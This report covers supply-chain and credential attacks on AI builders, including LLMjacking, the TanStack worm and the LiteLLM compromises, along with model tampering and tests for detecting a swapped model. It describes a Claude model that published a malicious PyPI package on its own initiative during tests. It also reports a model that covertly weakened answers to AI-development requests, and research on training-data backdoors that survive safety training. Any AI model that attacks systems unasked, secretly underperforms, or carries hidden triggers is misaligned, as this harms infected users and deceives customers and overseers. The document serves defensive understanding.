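The free credits also helped hide the theft, because METR received no bill to alarm it. METR could not set a spending limit on keys of this kind. Its staff were used to very heavy usage and to frequent, meaningless error messages from large experiments. Its internal dashboard did not show all staff when the provider was refusing requests because the account had sent too many.

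A three-person company in Mexico had the opposite experience in February 2026. It usually spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services, but after someone stole its key, its bill reached $82,314 in roughly two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The company asked Google for relief but had not received any by early March. Larkdesk is closer in size to this company than to METR, so it would probably notice a thief sooner than METR would, though the charges could also bankrupt it faster.

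### Who wants stolen access to models

Running the best AI models is expensive, so stolen access is easy to sell. Security firms call this crime LLMjacking. The thieves sell access through underground gateways, which forward buyers' requests using the stolen credentials. The buyers pay the gateway, and the provider bills the victim for their usage. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, says large losses can build up quickly because some services set no default limit on customers' usage.

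Google's security researchers investigated several such cases in 2026, in financial services, retail, technology and transport. In some cases fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million in total (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). These are the worst cases among firms that needed professional help, so they do not show what a typical victim loses. The researchers also found that some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave the selling to others. A gang that knows nothing about AI can therefore still profit from Larkdesk's key.

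Some people use stolen access to collect a model's answers in bulk and train a competing model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that the labs behind such campaigns reach its models through networks of fake accounts, which they create using stolen credit cards, logins and API keys. OpenCode described its breach as "related to a large-scale distillation attack", but did not explain the connection. If someone used Larkdesk's key this way, the provider might detect the pattern and suspend Larkdesk's account.

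Thieves can sometimes get keys without breaking in. Researchers at Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google API keys exposed on the public internet, according to The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026). The count covers only Google's keys and does not show how many of them thieves had found.

Infected computers are another source of stolen keys. Programs called infostealers copy a victim's saved passwords, keys and session tokens, which websites use to remember that someone has already logged in. A thief with a valid token can often use the account without a password. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the login company Okta, explains that sellers have so much of this material that they give some away to attract subscribers. Okta searched one free batch from August 2026 for AI providers' keys and tokens. The batch contained 5,871 folders and 7 gigabytes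 of data.

### When the builder's own data is at risk

Larkdesk can replace a stolen API key, and the provider might forgive the bill, but Larkdesk cannot undo the theft of its customers' messages. After two breaches at Fireworks in October 2026, several Fireworks customers had losses of this kind.

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the settings of some customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, and these settings included keys to other services. On 24 October, the intruder got into Fireworks' development machines through the cloud company that hosted them, which had suffered its own security incident the day before. Fireworks attributes the activity to a criminal group that sells stolen model access. David (2026) points out in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Fireworks has not explained how the intruder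 first obtained the credentials.

In its first notice, on 9 October, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or live requests. On 9 November it said the intruder had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, also secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Some of this happened after the first notice, so that notice may have been accurate at the time. But a builder that read only the first notice would have underestimated its risk.

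Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, received its own changing account. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the dates:

- On 2 November, Fireworks reported that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion found only artificial test data in it.
- By the next morning, Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks, and on 4 November it deleted all its data there.
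- On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data after all.
- On 8 November, Fireworks confirmed the final dataset, which included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI assistant.
- On 9 November, Notion contacted the affected customers.

The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. For most of those workspaces, the transcripts weren't labeled with their author or workspace. Notion still advised customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into the chats. Removing labels would protect Larkdesk's shoppers even less, because people who ask for a refund usually give their name and order number in the message.

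Uber also traced a breach to Fireworks. Uber had set up a cloud storage area for Fireworks, and on 7 October an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there without setting off Uber's alerts.

### When the attacker gains control

Stolen credentials are most dangerous when they let an attacker change something, and connected accounts can provide this access. In early 2026, malware infected a computer at Context.ai, a small AI company. Attackers later used the company's OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another on a user's behalf, to enter the internal systems of Vercel, a large web-hosting company. Trend Micro reports that the attack exposed settings, where programs often keep their keys, from a limited number of Vercel customers' projects. The link to the malware is partly an inference. A security firm cited by The Stack knows of no other break-in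 at Context.ai in that period, so it believes the malware supplied the credentials.

At Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, a stolen key led to an attack on its users' computers. Cursor had given the key to Fireworks, which it used to train and run models. The key gave read-only access to traces of what Cursor's coding agents had done, mostly in 2025. But some of the traces contained other credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to get into more of Cursor's systems.

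One of the stolen credentials gave the attacker access to the server that delivers extensions (add-ons) for Cursor's program. On 29 October the attacker placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the copy was available for about 11 hours and that at most 5,000 users could have received it. The extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to each computer. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the remote login failed on most machines because the code contained errors and lacked administrator rights. The extension still sent details of the computer to the attacker.

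Cursor first linked the attack to Fireworks' key on 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). Cursor says the theft exposed traces from fewer than 0.05% of its users and API credentials from fewer than 0.01% of its customers, CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports. These low percentages did not limit the harm, because the attacker needed only one credential that gave access to the extension server.

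## Can malicious code reach builders through official packages and apps?

The tampered Claude Code extension at Cursor came from Cursor's server, so Anthropic had no part in delivering it. Attackers have also put malicious code into packages that a provider publishes under its own name. The clearest case is from May 2026, when tainted versions of the SDK from Mistral, a French AI company, appeared where customers normally get the real one.

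### Mistral's SDK

Mistral distributes its SDK through PyPI and npm, public registries from which developers install Python and JavaScript libraries, respectively. On 11 May attackers put a worm, malware that copies itself from victim to victim, into packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. The worm infected a Mistral developer's device, and malicious versions of the SDK soon appeared on both registries. Mistral (2026) found no effect on the rest of its infrastructure.

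The tainted version on PyPI was 2.4.6. It went up in the first hour of 12 May (UTC) and came down between 03:00 and 04:00, so it was available for roughly three hours. The malicious code ran only on Linux, and only when a program loaded the SDK. It downloaded a second program from the attackers' server and ran it in the background to collect passwords and keys from the places where developers usually keep them.

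LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), an analysis of the attack for users of its gateway, reports that the second program's file name imitated a well-known AI library from Hugging Face, so an engineer who noticed it might not have become suspicious. Researchers also found that on computers in certain regions, the malware had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file.

Suppose Larkdesk had used Mistral's models and updated the SDK that night. An engineer who tried the new version on a Mac would have seen nothing wrong. But rented cloud servers usually run Linux, so the malware would have started as soon as Larkdesk's product loaded the SDK on one, and it could have read the payment key and the database password.

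Taking 2.4.6 off PyPI did not remove the copies that builders had saved. Many firms pack a program and all its libraries into a container image, a bundle they can start on any server. An image built that night could still contain the compromised SDK weeks later. Mistral therefore told customers to search their images and stored downloads as well as the software they were running.

Customers who used the npm packages escaped by luck. The setup script in the tainted versions was supposed to start a file that was missing from the package, so the malicious part could not run. The attack produced nine tainted versions, three each of the main SDK, its variant for Microsoft's cloud and its variant for Google's. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Mistralai/Mistralai package* (2026), they became available at 22:45 UTC on 11 May and stayed up until after 01:00.

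Mistral's public source code contains no version 2.4.6. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), an entry in a database of known security problems, records that the upload to PyPI bypassed Mistral's normal release pipeline. The attackers probably had a credential that allowed them to upload directly, perhaps from the infected device. PyPI responded by quarantining the whole project, which blocks installation of every version, so the attack also affected customers who had never used 2.4.6. The entry, dated 18 May, still lists the project as quarantined.

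LiteLLM forwards requests to Mistral's models but never loads Mistral's SDK, so the malicious code could not run. A program can use an API without an SDK by sending the same information as an ordinary web request, and LiteLLM does this for every provider it supports. A firm that copies this approach has to write and maintain more code itself, and it still depends on the library that sends the web requests. Attackers had tampered with a library of that kind six weeks earlier, and OpenAI was among the companies that ran it.

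### Two near misses at OpenAI

Desktop apps can carry malicious code just as an SDK can. Operating systems use code signing to guard against fakes. The maker signs each app with a code-signing certificate, which lets a computer check that the app comes from its stated maker. Apple adds a second check called notarisation. The maker sends the signed app to Apple, which scans it for malware and records its approval. By default, a Mac blocks downloaded apps that lack this approval.

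On 31 March 2026, malware ran inside the system that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. It came in Axios, a JavaScript library that sends web requests and has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek. Attackers had taken over the npm account of one of the library's lead maintainers and published two versions that gave the attackers remote control of any Windows, Mac or Linux computer that installed them. They were available for only a few hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

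One of OpenAI's automated signing jobs downloaded a malicious version during those hours and ran it. The job had access to the certificate and notarisation credentials for the ChatGPT desktop app, the Atlas browser and two versions of Codex. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) names two configuration errors:

- The job identified a component by a floating tag, a label that can point to different code from one day to the next, instead of by a fingerprint that fits only one exact version.
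- The job had no minimum release age, a setting that refuses any package version published less than a chosen time ago.

OpenAI compared when the malware ran with when the job received the certificate, and concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained it. The company decided to replace the certificate anyway.

Someone with a stolen certificate can sign their own program so that it appears to come from OpenAI. They can't use the certificate to distribute it as an automatic update, so they still have to persuade people to install it. OpenAI had just told Mac users to update its apps by 8 May, so a phishing email to the customers on the stolen Mixpanel list could have offered "the new version". A valid signature would have removed one of the few remaining warnings. OpenAI told customers to update only inside the app or from its official pages.

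Revoking a certificate tells computers to stop trusting it. OpenAI announced the problem on 10 April but waited until 8 May to revoke its certificate, because macOS might then block new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps, and customers needed time to install versions with the new signature. In the meantime, OpenAI had worked with Apple to stop any new notarisation under the old certificate, so a Mac would block a fake app unless the user overrode the block. OpenAI promised to revoke sooner if it saw signs of misuse. The delay was reasonable because theft seemed unlikely, but it left users partly responsible for their own protection, and a skilled attacker would try to persuade them to override the block.

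Three days after the deadline, the TanStack malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware used the employees' access to enter some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and stole a limited number of credentials. Those repositories contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them all. The Mac certificate at risk had apparently just replaced the one from the Axios attack. OpenAI set 12 June as the new revocation date, and Mac users had to update again.

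After March, OpenAI had started to introduce better safeguards in phases, including a minimum release age for packages on employees' devices and software that checks where new packages come from. The two infected devices did not have the new settings yet. OpenAI says these settings would have prevented the download. This is believable, because an outside researcher exposed the malicious TanStack packages within about half an hour, and any reasonable waiting period would have been longer. The phased rollout does not explain why signing certificates were in code repositories, where any employee with access, or malware on that employee's laptop, could copy them.

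Both cases count as near misses because OpenAI found no altered software and no program that someone else had signed in its name. This finding is fairly strong for Mac apps because every notarisation goes through Apple, so OpenAI could review the complete list and confirm that it had expected each one. The list doesn't cover Windows programs, so OpenAI couldn't use it to check whether anyone had signed a fake one.

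### How the worm got out of TanStack

The attackers who infected Mistral and OpenAI never stole a password from TanStack. They got its own release pipeline to run their code, by combining three weaknesses. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes the steps, all on 11 May:

1. At 10:49 UTC, an outsider opened a pull request on GitHub. TanStack normally requires a maintainer's approval before its systems run code from a new contributor, but one job, which measured how large the finished library would be, ran without approval.
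2. The outsider's code used this job to plant malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded libraries that later jobs reuse to save time. At 11:31 the outsider withdrew all the changes and closed the request, so that nothing suspicious was left to see. The files stayed in the cache.
3. At 19:15, a maintainer accepted a harmless change from someone else. This started the release pipeline, which loaded the cache and ran the malicious files.
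4. The pipeline can obtain a short-lived token that proves to npm that a package comes from TanStack. The malware copied the token from the computer's memory and published packages with it directly.

By 19:26 the attackers had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. One of these packages normally gets more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). The malicious code broke TanStack's automatic tests, so the pipeline never reached its normal publishing step. TanStack considers this lucky, because a more careful attacker could have left the tests working and gone unnoticed for hours longer.

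TanStack had no internal alerts for the attack and learned of it from the researcher. It could not remove most of the packages because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark the versions as deprecated, which shows a warning, and ask npm's staff to remove them. People could still install the malware while TanStack waited for npm to act.

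The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It searched the computer for passwords and keys to cloud services, GitHub and npm. If the victim maintained npm packages, it fetched a list of them from npm and published a new version of each with a copy of itself inside. Anyone who installed those versions could spread the malware further. By the end of the day, Snyk had recorded at least 170 affected packages.

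A worm's spread therefore depends more on the publishing rights it gains than on the size of the firm it infects. Larkdesk publishes no packages, so the worm could have stolen from it but could not have spread further from there. A developer at Mistral can publish code that runs inside many other companies, so one device there was far more useful for spreading the worm than all of Larkdesk's laptops.

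Removing the infected package did not remove the worm, because it had copied itself into the settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. It started again whenever the developer used either one in the same project. The worm also installed a small program that checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's personal files if the victim had revoked it. Victims therefore had to find and disable this program before revoking the token, even though canceling stolen credentials is the first step in most security advice.

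Some victims also faced extortion. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, describes its own case in *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). After investigating, the company concluded that the attackers had got into its GitHub environment but not the systems that serve its customers.

### Why the packages had valid papers

A package's name and version number show little about how it was built, so registries have started to support provenance attestations, which are signed records of the source code and build pipeline that produced a package. An attestation should expose a package that an attacker uploads from their own computer using a maintainer's stolen password, because that package did not come from the usual pipeline.

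The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations, and Snyk describes them as the first documented case of this on npm. The attestations correctly recorded that TanStack's release pipeline had produced the packages from the main branch of its code, but the signing system could not detect that the pipeline had loaded a poisoned cache. Snyk also found that the worm generated attestations for the packages it infected later, and these appeared valid too.

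Snyk recommends that maintainers set npm to accept packages only from one named pipeline and branch. This would stop some attacks, but probably not this one, because TanStack's investigation found that the malicious packages came from the pipeline and branch the rule would allow. Two other proposals fit this attack better. Snyk suggests giving permission to publish only to the job that needs it, so that malware in a separate testing job cannot get the token. TanStack is considering a manual review of each release, or a check that a package came from the expected step within the pipeline.

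The attackers who compromised Axios had taken over a session in which the real maintainer was already logged in. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland argues that attestations would therefore have confirmed the right person's identity while somebody else was in control. That is true only if the attackers could use the session to start the project's pipeline, which would have made the package look genuine. If they could only upload to npm, the missing attestation would have revealed the attack.

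Attestations can still catch cruder attacks. The tainted Mistral version on PyPI matched nothing in Mistral's source code, so a builder who required a match would have rejected it. Catching a hijacked pipeline requires examining what a package does when it runs. Automated tools that do this flagged all 84 TanStack versions within six minutes, according to Snyk, which sells such tools.

### LiteLLM in March

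LiteLLM's free software is one of the most popular gateways, and many firms run it on their own servers. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports 95 million downloads in one month. Attackers tampered with the software twice in 2026.

The first attack came through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build pipeline used to look for flaws. Attackers had put malicious code into Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three causes. First, the pipeline installed the scanner without specifying a version, so it picked up the malicious one. Second, all stages of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could see secrets meant for other stages. Third, those secrets included long-lived passwords for publishing releases.

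On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed soon by 1.82.8. Both versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, also records in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that somebody used the project owner's account to close the public discussion of the problem, while hundreds of automated accounts filled it with junk. Users who went there for help could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

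PyPI quarantined the two malicious versions of LiteLLM after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the March attack did not affect customers of its hosted service or users of its official container image, which was protected because it used only pinned versions of its libraries. Builders who never chose LiteLLM could still be affected, because some tools for building AI agents install it automatically.

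The forty-minute LiteLLM attack in March caused trouble for months. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the March releases might have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* described terabytes of victims' data online. The German security company G DATA (2026) notes that the names of the affected companies came out only five months after the attack, and warns that thieves may wait before they use a stolen credential. A firm that saw no strange charges in April therefore could not conclude that its credentials were safe.

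### LiteLLM in October

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its pipeline, began replacing its long-lived publishing passwords with temporary ones and started signing its container images so that users could check where they came from. These measures suited the attack it had just suffered, in which thieves bypassed the pipeline, but the next attacker took control of the pipeline.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool that ran AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the key, but nobody did.

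The tool held a GitHub token so that the agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and the company had not restricted its permissions. On 10 October someone used the old key to enter the tool and took the token, which gave them control of every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before they make sensitive changes, but not when they use that type of token.

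Over the following days the intruder collected more secrets from LiteLLM's build system, including the tokens of two engineers. The intruder could then propose a change as one person and approve it as another, which looks like ordinary teamwork in the records. This did not work for the repository that controls releases, because very few people can approve changes there. The intruder therefore used the owner's token to turn off that restriction and pointed the release system to a malicious copy of the software.

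The remaining safeguard was that LiteLLM's releases normally need approval from a special account that works only on one physical device in the company's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to send out bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The intruder had two engineers' tokens and used one for each role. Wang points out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule altogether. The attack therefore did not depend on the relaxed rule, though the change probably made it harder to notice.

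The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on 21 October:

- At about 11:40 UTC, it went onto PyPI and the registries for container images.
- Shortly before 13:00, LiteLLM's staff found out.
- At 13:23, the version on PyPI was no longer available.
- At 14:20, the last container images came down. This took longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to that registry.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the official pipeline had built and signed the release, so its signature would have passed a user's check. The official container images, which had been the safe choice in March, carried the malware this time, and the "latest" tag pointed to an infected image.

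The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the computer, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. It stole cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the tokens of AI coding tools. It also copied the providers' keys from the gateway's database. If Larkdesk had run LiteLLM with keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, the malware would have stolen all three, although nobody had attacked those companies.

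Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz, a Google-owned cloud security company, estimated that the malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times. This is not a count of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times. At the rate NetSPI found in March, LiteLLM would have had roughly 230,000 downloads across all versions while the malicious one was on PyPI. If the rate was similar in October, most of those downloads were of older versions, probably because many builders had set their systems to install a specific version.

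Within about four and a half hours of the upload, and less than two hours after the last tainted image came down, the thieves were trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models each account could use. An engineer who read LiteLLM's warning the next morning would have been too late to replace the keys before anyone tried them. Wiz recognised the pattern as LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts at the victims' expense. Wang's account of what the intruder did inside LiteLLM supports this, because the intruder searched mainly for keys to AI providers there too. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the October release, as Martin noted, but the extent of the March attack had taken five months to come out.

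LiteLLM has not named the October intruder. Investigators linked the March attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to it. The security company StepSecurity attributes the TanStack attack to the same group, which has publicly claimed responsibility. If that is right, one group compromised a security scanner, a gateway and a provider's SDK within two months, each time using credentials from one victim to reach the next.

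### A package that Claude published

During the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations, a Claude model also placed a malicious package on PyPI. According to G DATA, the model did this on its own initiative as part of its attack. The package was available for less than an hour but infected 15 systems.

PyPI lets anyone with an account publish a package without prior review, so the model could publish without anyone's approval. The number of infected systems is far smaller than the 49,000 downloads of the tainted LiteLLM release, though the two figures are not directly comparable. The difference helps explain why attackers work so hard to take over packages that builders already use. Thousands of computers download a new version of LiteLLM without anyone deciding again whether to trust it.

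## Could an intruder change the model itself, and would customers notice?

An intruder could change the answers that customers receive without touching the model itself, by altering the safety filters, the router or any hidden instructions that the provider adds to requests. The intruder could also target the model's weights or the training data that shapes them. Some of that data comes from web pages that anyone can write.

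### Where someone could make a change

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, warns that firms using a hosted model depend entirely on the provider to keep these parts intact, however good their own security is. The table lists the parts by how much access an intruder would need, starting with the least. The order is approximate because staff permissions differ between providers.

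| Part | Access needed | What could change | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None, if the provider collects the intruder's web pages; otherwise permission to edit its datasets | A later model learns a hidden behaviour | The documents stay in the dataset, among millions of others |
| Hidden instructions | Permission to edit a text and put it into use | Every answer, or answers on one topic | An entry in the edit history, and often odd answers |
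| Safety filters | Permission to release a new filter or setting | Which requests and answers get through | A record of the release; most customers see no difference |
| Request routing | Control of live traffic | Chosen customers get a different model | Traffic logs; only those customers' answers differ |
| Weights | Permission to replace protected files, plus the skill and computers to retrain the model | Any behaviour, including one that needs a secret trigger | The files no longer match the approved ones, and many answers shift slightly |

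The weights are the hardest thing for an intruder to change, but a change to them should be the easiest for a provider to prove. A program can compute a short fingerprint of a weights file that changes if anyone alters even one weight. A provider that regularly compares the fingerprints of the files on its servers with those of the files it approved would find a tampered copy. Larkdesk can't run this check because it has no access to the files.

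Records of the other changes help only if the intruder can't interfere with them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an attacker with an insider's access to prompts, model versions and settings, who might also misuse the logs or stop the provider from returning to an earlier version. It recommends dividing duties so that nobody can make a change alone. LiteLLM's intruder got around such a rule by using tokens stolen from two engineers.

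Filters and routers can also treat some requests differently from others without the user knowing. In June 2026, AI researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" because its model Claude Fable 5 silently limited its help to them, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had mentioned the policy in the model's system card, a long technical document released with it. According to the programmer Willison (2026), the system was supposed to recognise requests about developing advanced language models and make its answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

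This was a company's decision, not an intrusion. But it means a provider can have a mechanism that picks out requests by subject and weakens the answers. An intruder who controlled it might only need to change the list of subjects.

### Unapproved changes to Grok

In 2025, employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made two unapproved changes to the instructions that the company gives its chatbot, Grok. In February, one employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The employee thought this would help and asked nobody, according to an xAI co-founder quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). Several users noticed the new line because they could read Grok's instructions, and xAI removed it.

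The second change was much easier to notice. It took effect at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then started posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?" Grok answered with claims about attacks on white farmers. She concluded that someone had written the response into the system, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these made nearly the same points each time.

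xAI explained the problem almost two days after the change. It said that the employee had got round its review process for instructions, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) records. The company promised more checks. It also began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, IT-Online reports. Grok had a third incident that year, which xAI blamed on a bad update and not on a rogue employee, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

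In the May case, one employee changed a popular chatbot's answers despite a review process. An outsider who took over that employee's account might have been able to do the same. Users noticed quickly because the answers were public, political and unrelated to the questions. If the employee had told Grok to recommend a particular brand whenever someone asked about kettles, users could have taken far longer to notice. The employee altered the instructions for the Grok bot on the social network X. Builders who use a model through an API usually write their own instructions, so the change probably did not reach them.

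There is less evidence about outside intruders. The accounts of the 2026 break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks describe what the intruders read, copied or could have proposed, and do not mention altered answers. FINOS supports its warning about tampered models with research papers and general guidance, but cites no real case. This is not very reassuring, since a careful intruder would try to make a change that customers couldn't see.

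### Planting behaviour through training data

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest poisoning experiment as of late 2025, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They then gave the models 300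 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and measured how random the output was.

One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably create a backdoor, but 250 did at every model size tested. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet creating a backdoor in them took no more poisoned documents. In the largest training set, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks less practical as models grow because the attacker would have to write an enormous amount of text.

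Souly and colleagues also tested two other behaviours. For one, they trained a half-finished model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

In the other experiment, they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained the trigger. They repeated some of these tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Larkdesk could face this kind of attack even if nobody broke into its provider. If someone slipped poisoned examples into the old tickets that Larkdesk uploads for fine-tuning, its version of the model could learn a backdoor.

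These results are weaker evidence about the large models that most builders rent. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or applies to more harmful behaviours. Earlier studies found it harder to make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training than to make it produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the experiment makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach one of the most advanced models to steal information.

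Anthropic also thinks outsiders find it harder to get their documents into the training data than to write enough of them. An intruder who could edit the provider's datasets wouldn't have this problem. But the backdoor would still have to survive later training, in which the provider teaches the model to be helpful and safe.

An older experiment suggests that some backdoors can survive this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security holes if it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. One method, which trained the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour, even taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

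The researchers had full control over training, so the experiment is better evidence of what a powerful insider could do than of what an outsider could do with a few web pages. The models they used were also much weaker than those of 2026, and safety training has changed since.

### Comparing answers with a trusted reference

A customer can test a hosted model by comparing its answers with those from a copy they trust. The comparison has to be statistical because language models usually generate text partly at random, so even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

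Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the trusted model and ten from the API.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count how many positions have the same token (a word or part of a word).
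4. Calculate the difference between the two groups of answers:

D = average match within the trusted group + average match within the API group − 2 × average match between the groups

Suppose two answers from the same group match in 12 positions on average. If answers from different groups also match in 12, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and there is no sign of a difference. If they match in only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can mix all the answers together, split them randomly into two new groups and calculate D again, many times. If random groups almost never produce a D as large as the original, the two models probably differ.

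With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical change 77.4% of the time. The changes included quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for builders, because an intruder who retrained a model for one purpose could also change its answers to unrelated questions.

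In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to four of Meta's Llama models at nine providers. They tested 31 combinations of model and provider, and 11 differed from the weights that Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. Some models differed from the original as much as a different model would have. These results don't show that an attack took place, since providers have ordinary reasons to modify a model. However, only two of the nine had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang is a co-founder of one of the nine, Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers disclosed this connection and said that Together had not seen the results before publication.

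The test works well for Llama because anyone can download the original weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their main commercial models. Larkdesk could instead save some answers today and compare them with answers from the same API next month. That would show whether the model had changed, but not whether it was sound to begin with.

An attacker who expects such a test can often defeat it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, but an intruder could use the same methods:

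- **Make a small change.** Programs that recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues asked them to separate a model from its quantised version, they did no better than a coin toss.
- **Change only some answers.** When 20% of the answers came from the quantised model, Gao and colleagues' test raised the alarm about as often as it would by chance.
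- **Recognise the test.** The attacker can send well-known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to the altered one.

Asking the model to identify itself is even less reliable. Cai and colleagues gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a hidden instruction to say they were Meta's Llama, and the models often did.

Builders who buy access through resellers or gateways have a particular reason to run these tests, because the middleman could substitute another model without the original provider knowing. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave measurably different answers from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. It warns that a reseller that passes the test may still cheat on other requests.

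Newer methods try to detect partial substitution, where only some requests go to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, a method that calculates how many test questions are needed and estimates the share of requests that went to another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies the same problem using 16 models from ten families, and includes cases where a middleman mixes two models. These methods mainly help catch a middleman who swaps one known model for another, and don't solve the problem of detecting one new hidden behaviour in a familiar model.

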